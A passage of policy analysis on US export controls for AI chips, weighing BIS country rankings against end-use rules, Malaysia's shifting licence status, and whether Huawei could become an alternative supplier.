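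A country's rank is a crude guide to either risk. Smugglers can set up a shell company in any country where chip exports do not yet need a licence, so BIS will have to keep adding countries to the list. Amir says Western companies dominate the large cloud operations in Malaysia, yet the new licence requirement falls on Malaysian companies. The worldwide part of the rule has neither problem, because it depends on who uses the chips rather than where they are.

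Countries also have trouble knowing how to improve their rank. Better customs enforcement may help, since BIS says it will consider enforcement when reviewing licences. But the UAE rose partly through military cooperation and investment, while Israel, one of Washington's closest military partners, has no equivalent route for its chip designers. In less than two years, Malaysia went from a limit on paper to almost free access and then to a licence requirement, with a different draft rule in between. A data centre takes years to build and pay off, so its owners have good reason to look for a second supplier even if they prefer American chips.

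Few of the countries that Washington ranked lower have turned to Huawei so far, but their choice depends on what Huawei can deliver. If its output reached Epoch AI's most optimistic projection for 2030, Beijing could offer them chips. A Malaysian operator might then accept a slower Chinese chip if it came without licence requirements, inspections or limits on whom the operator could serve.
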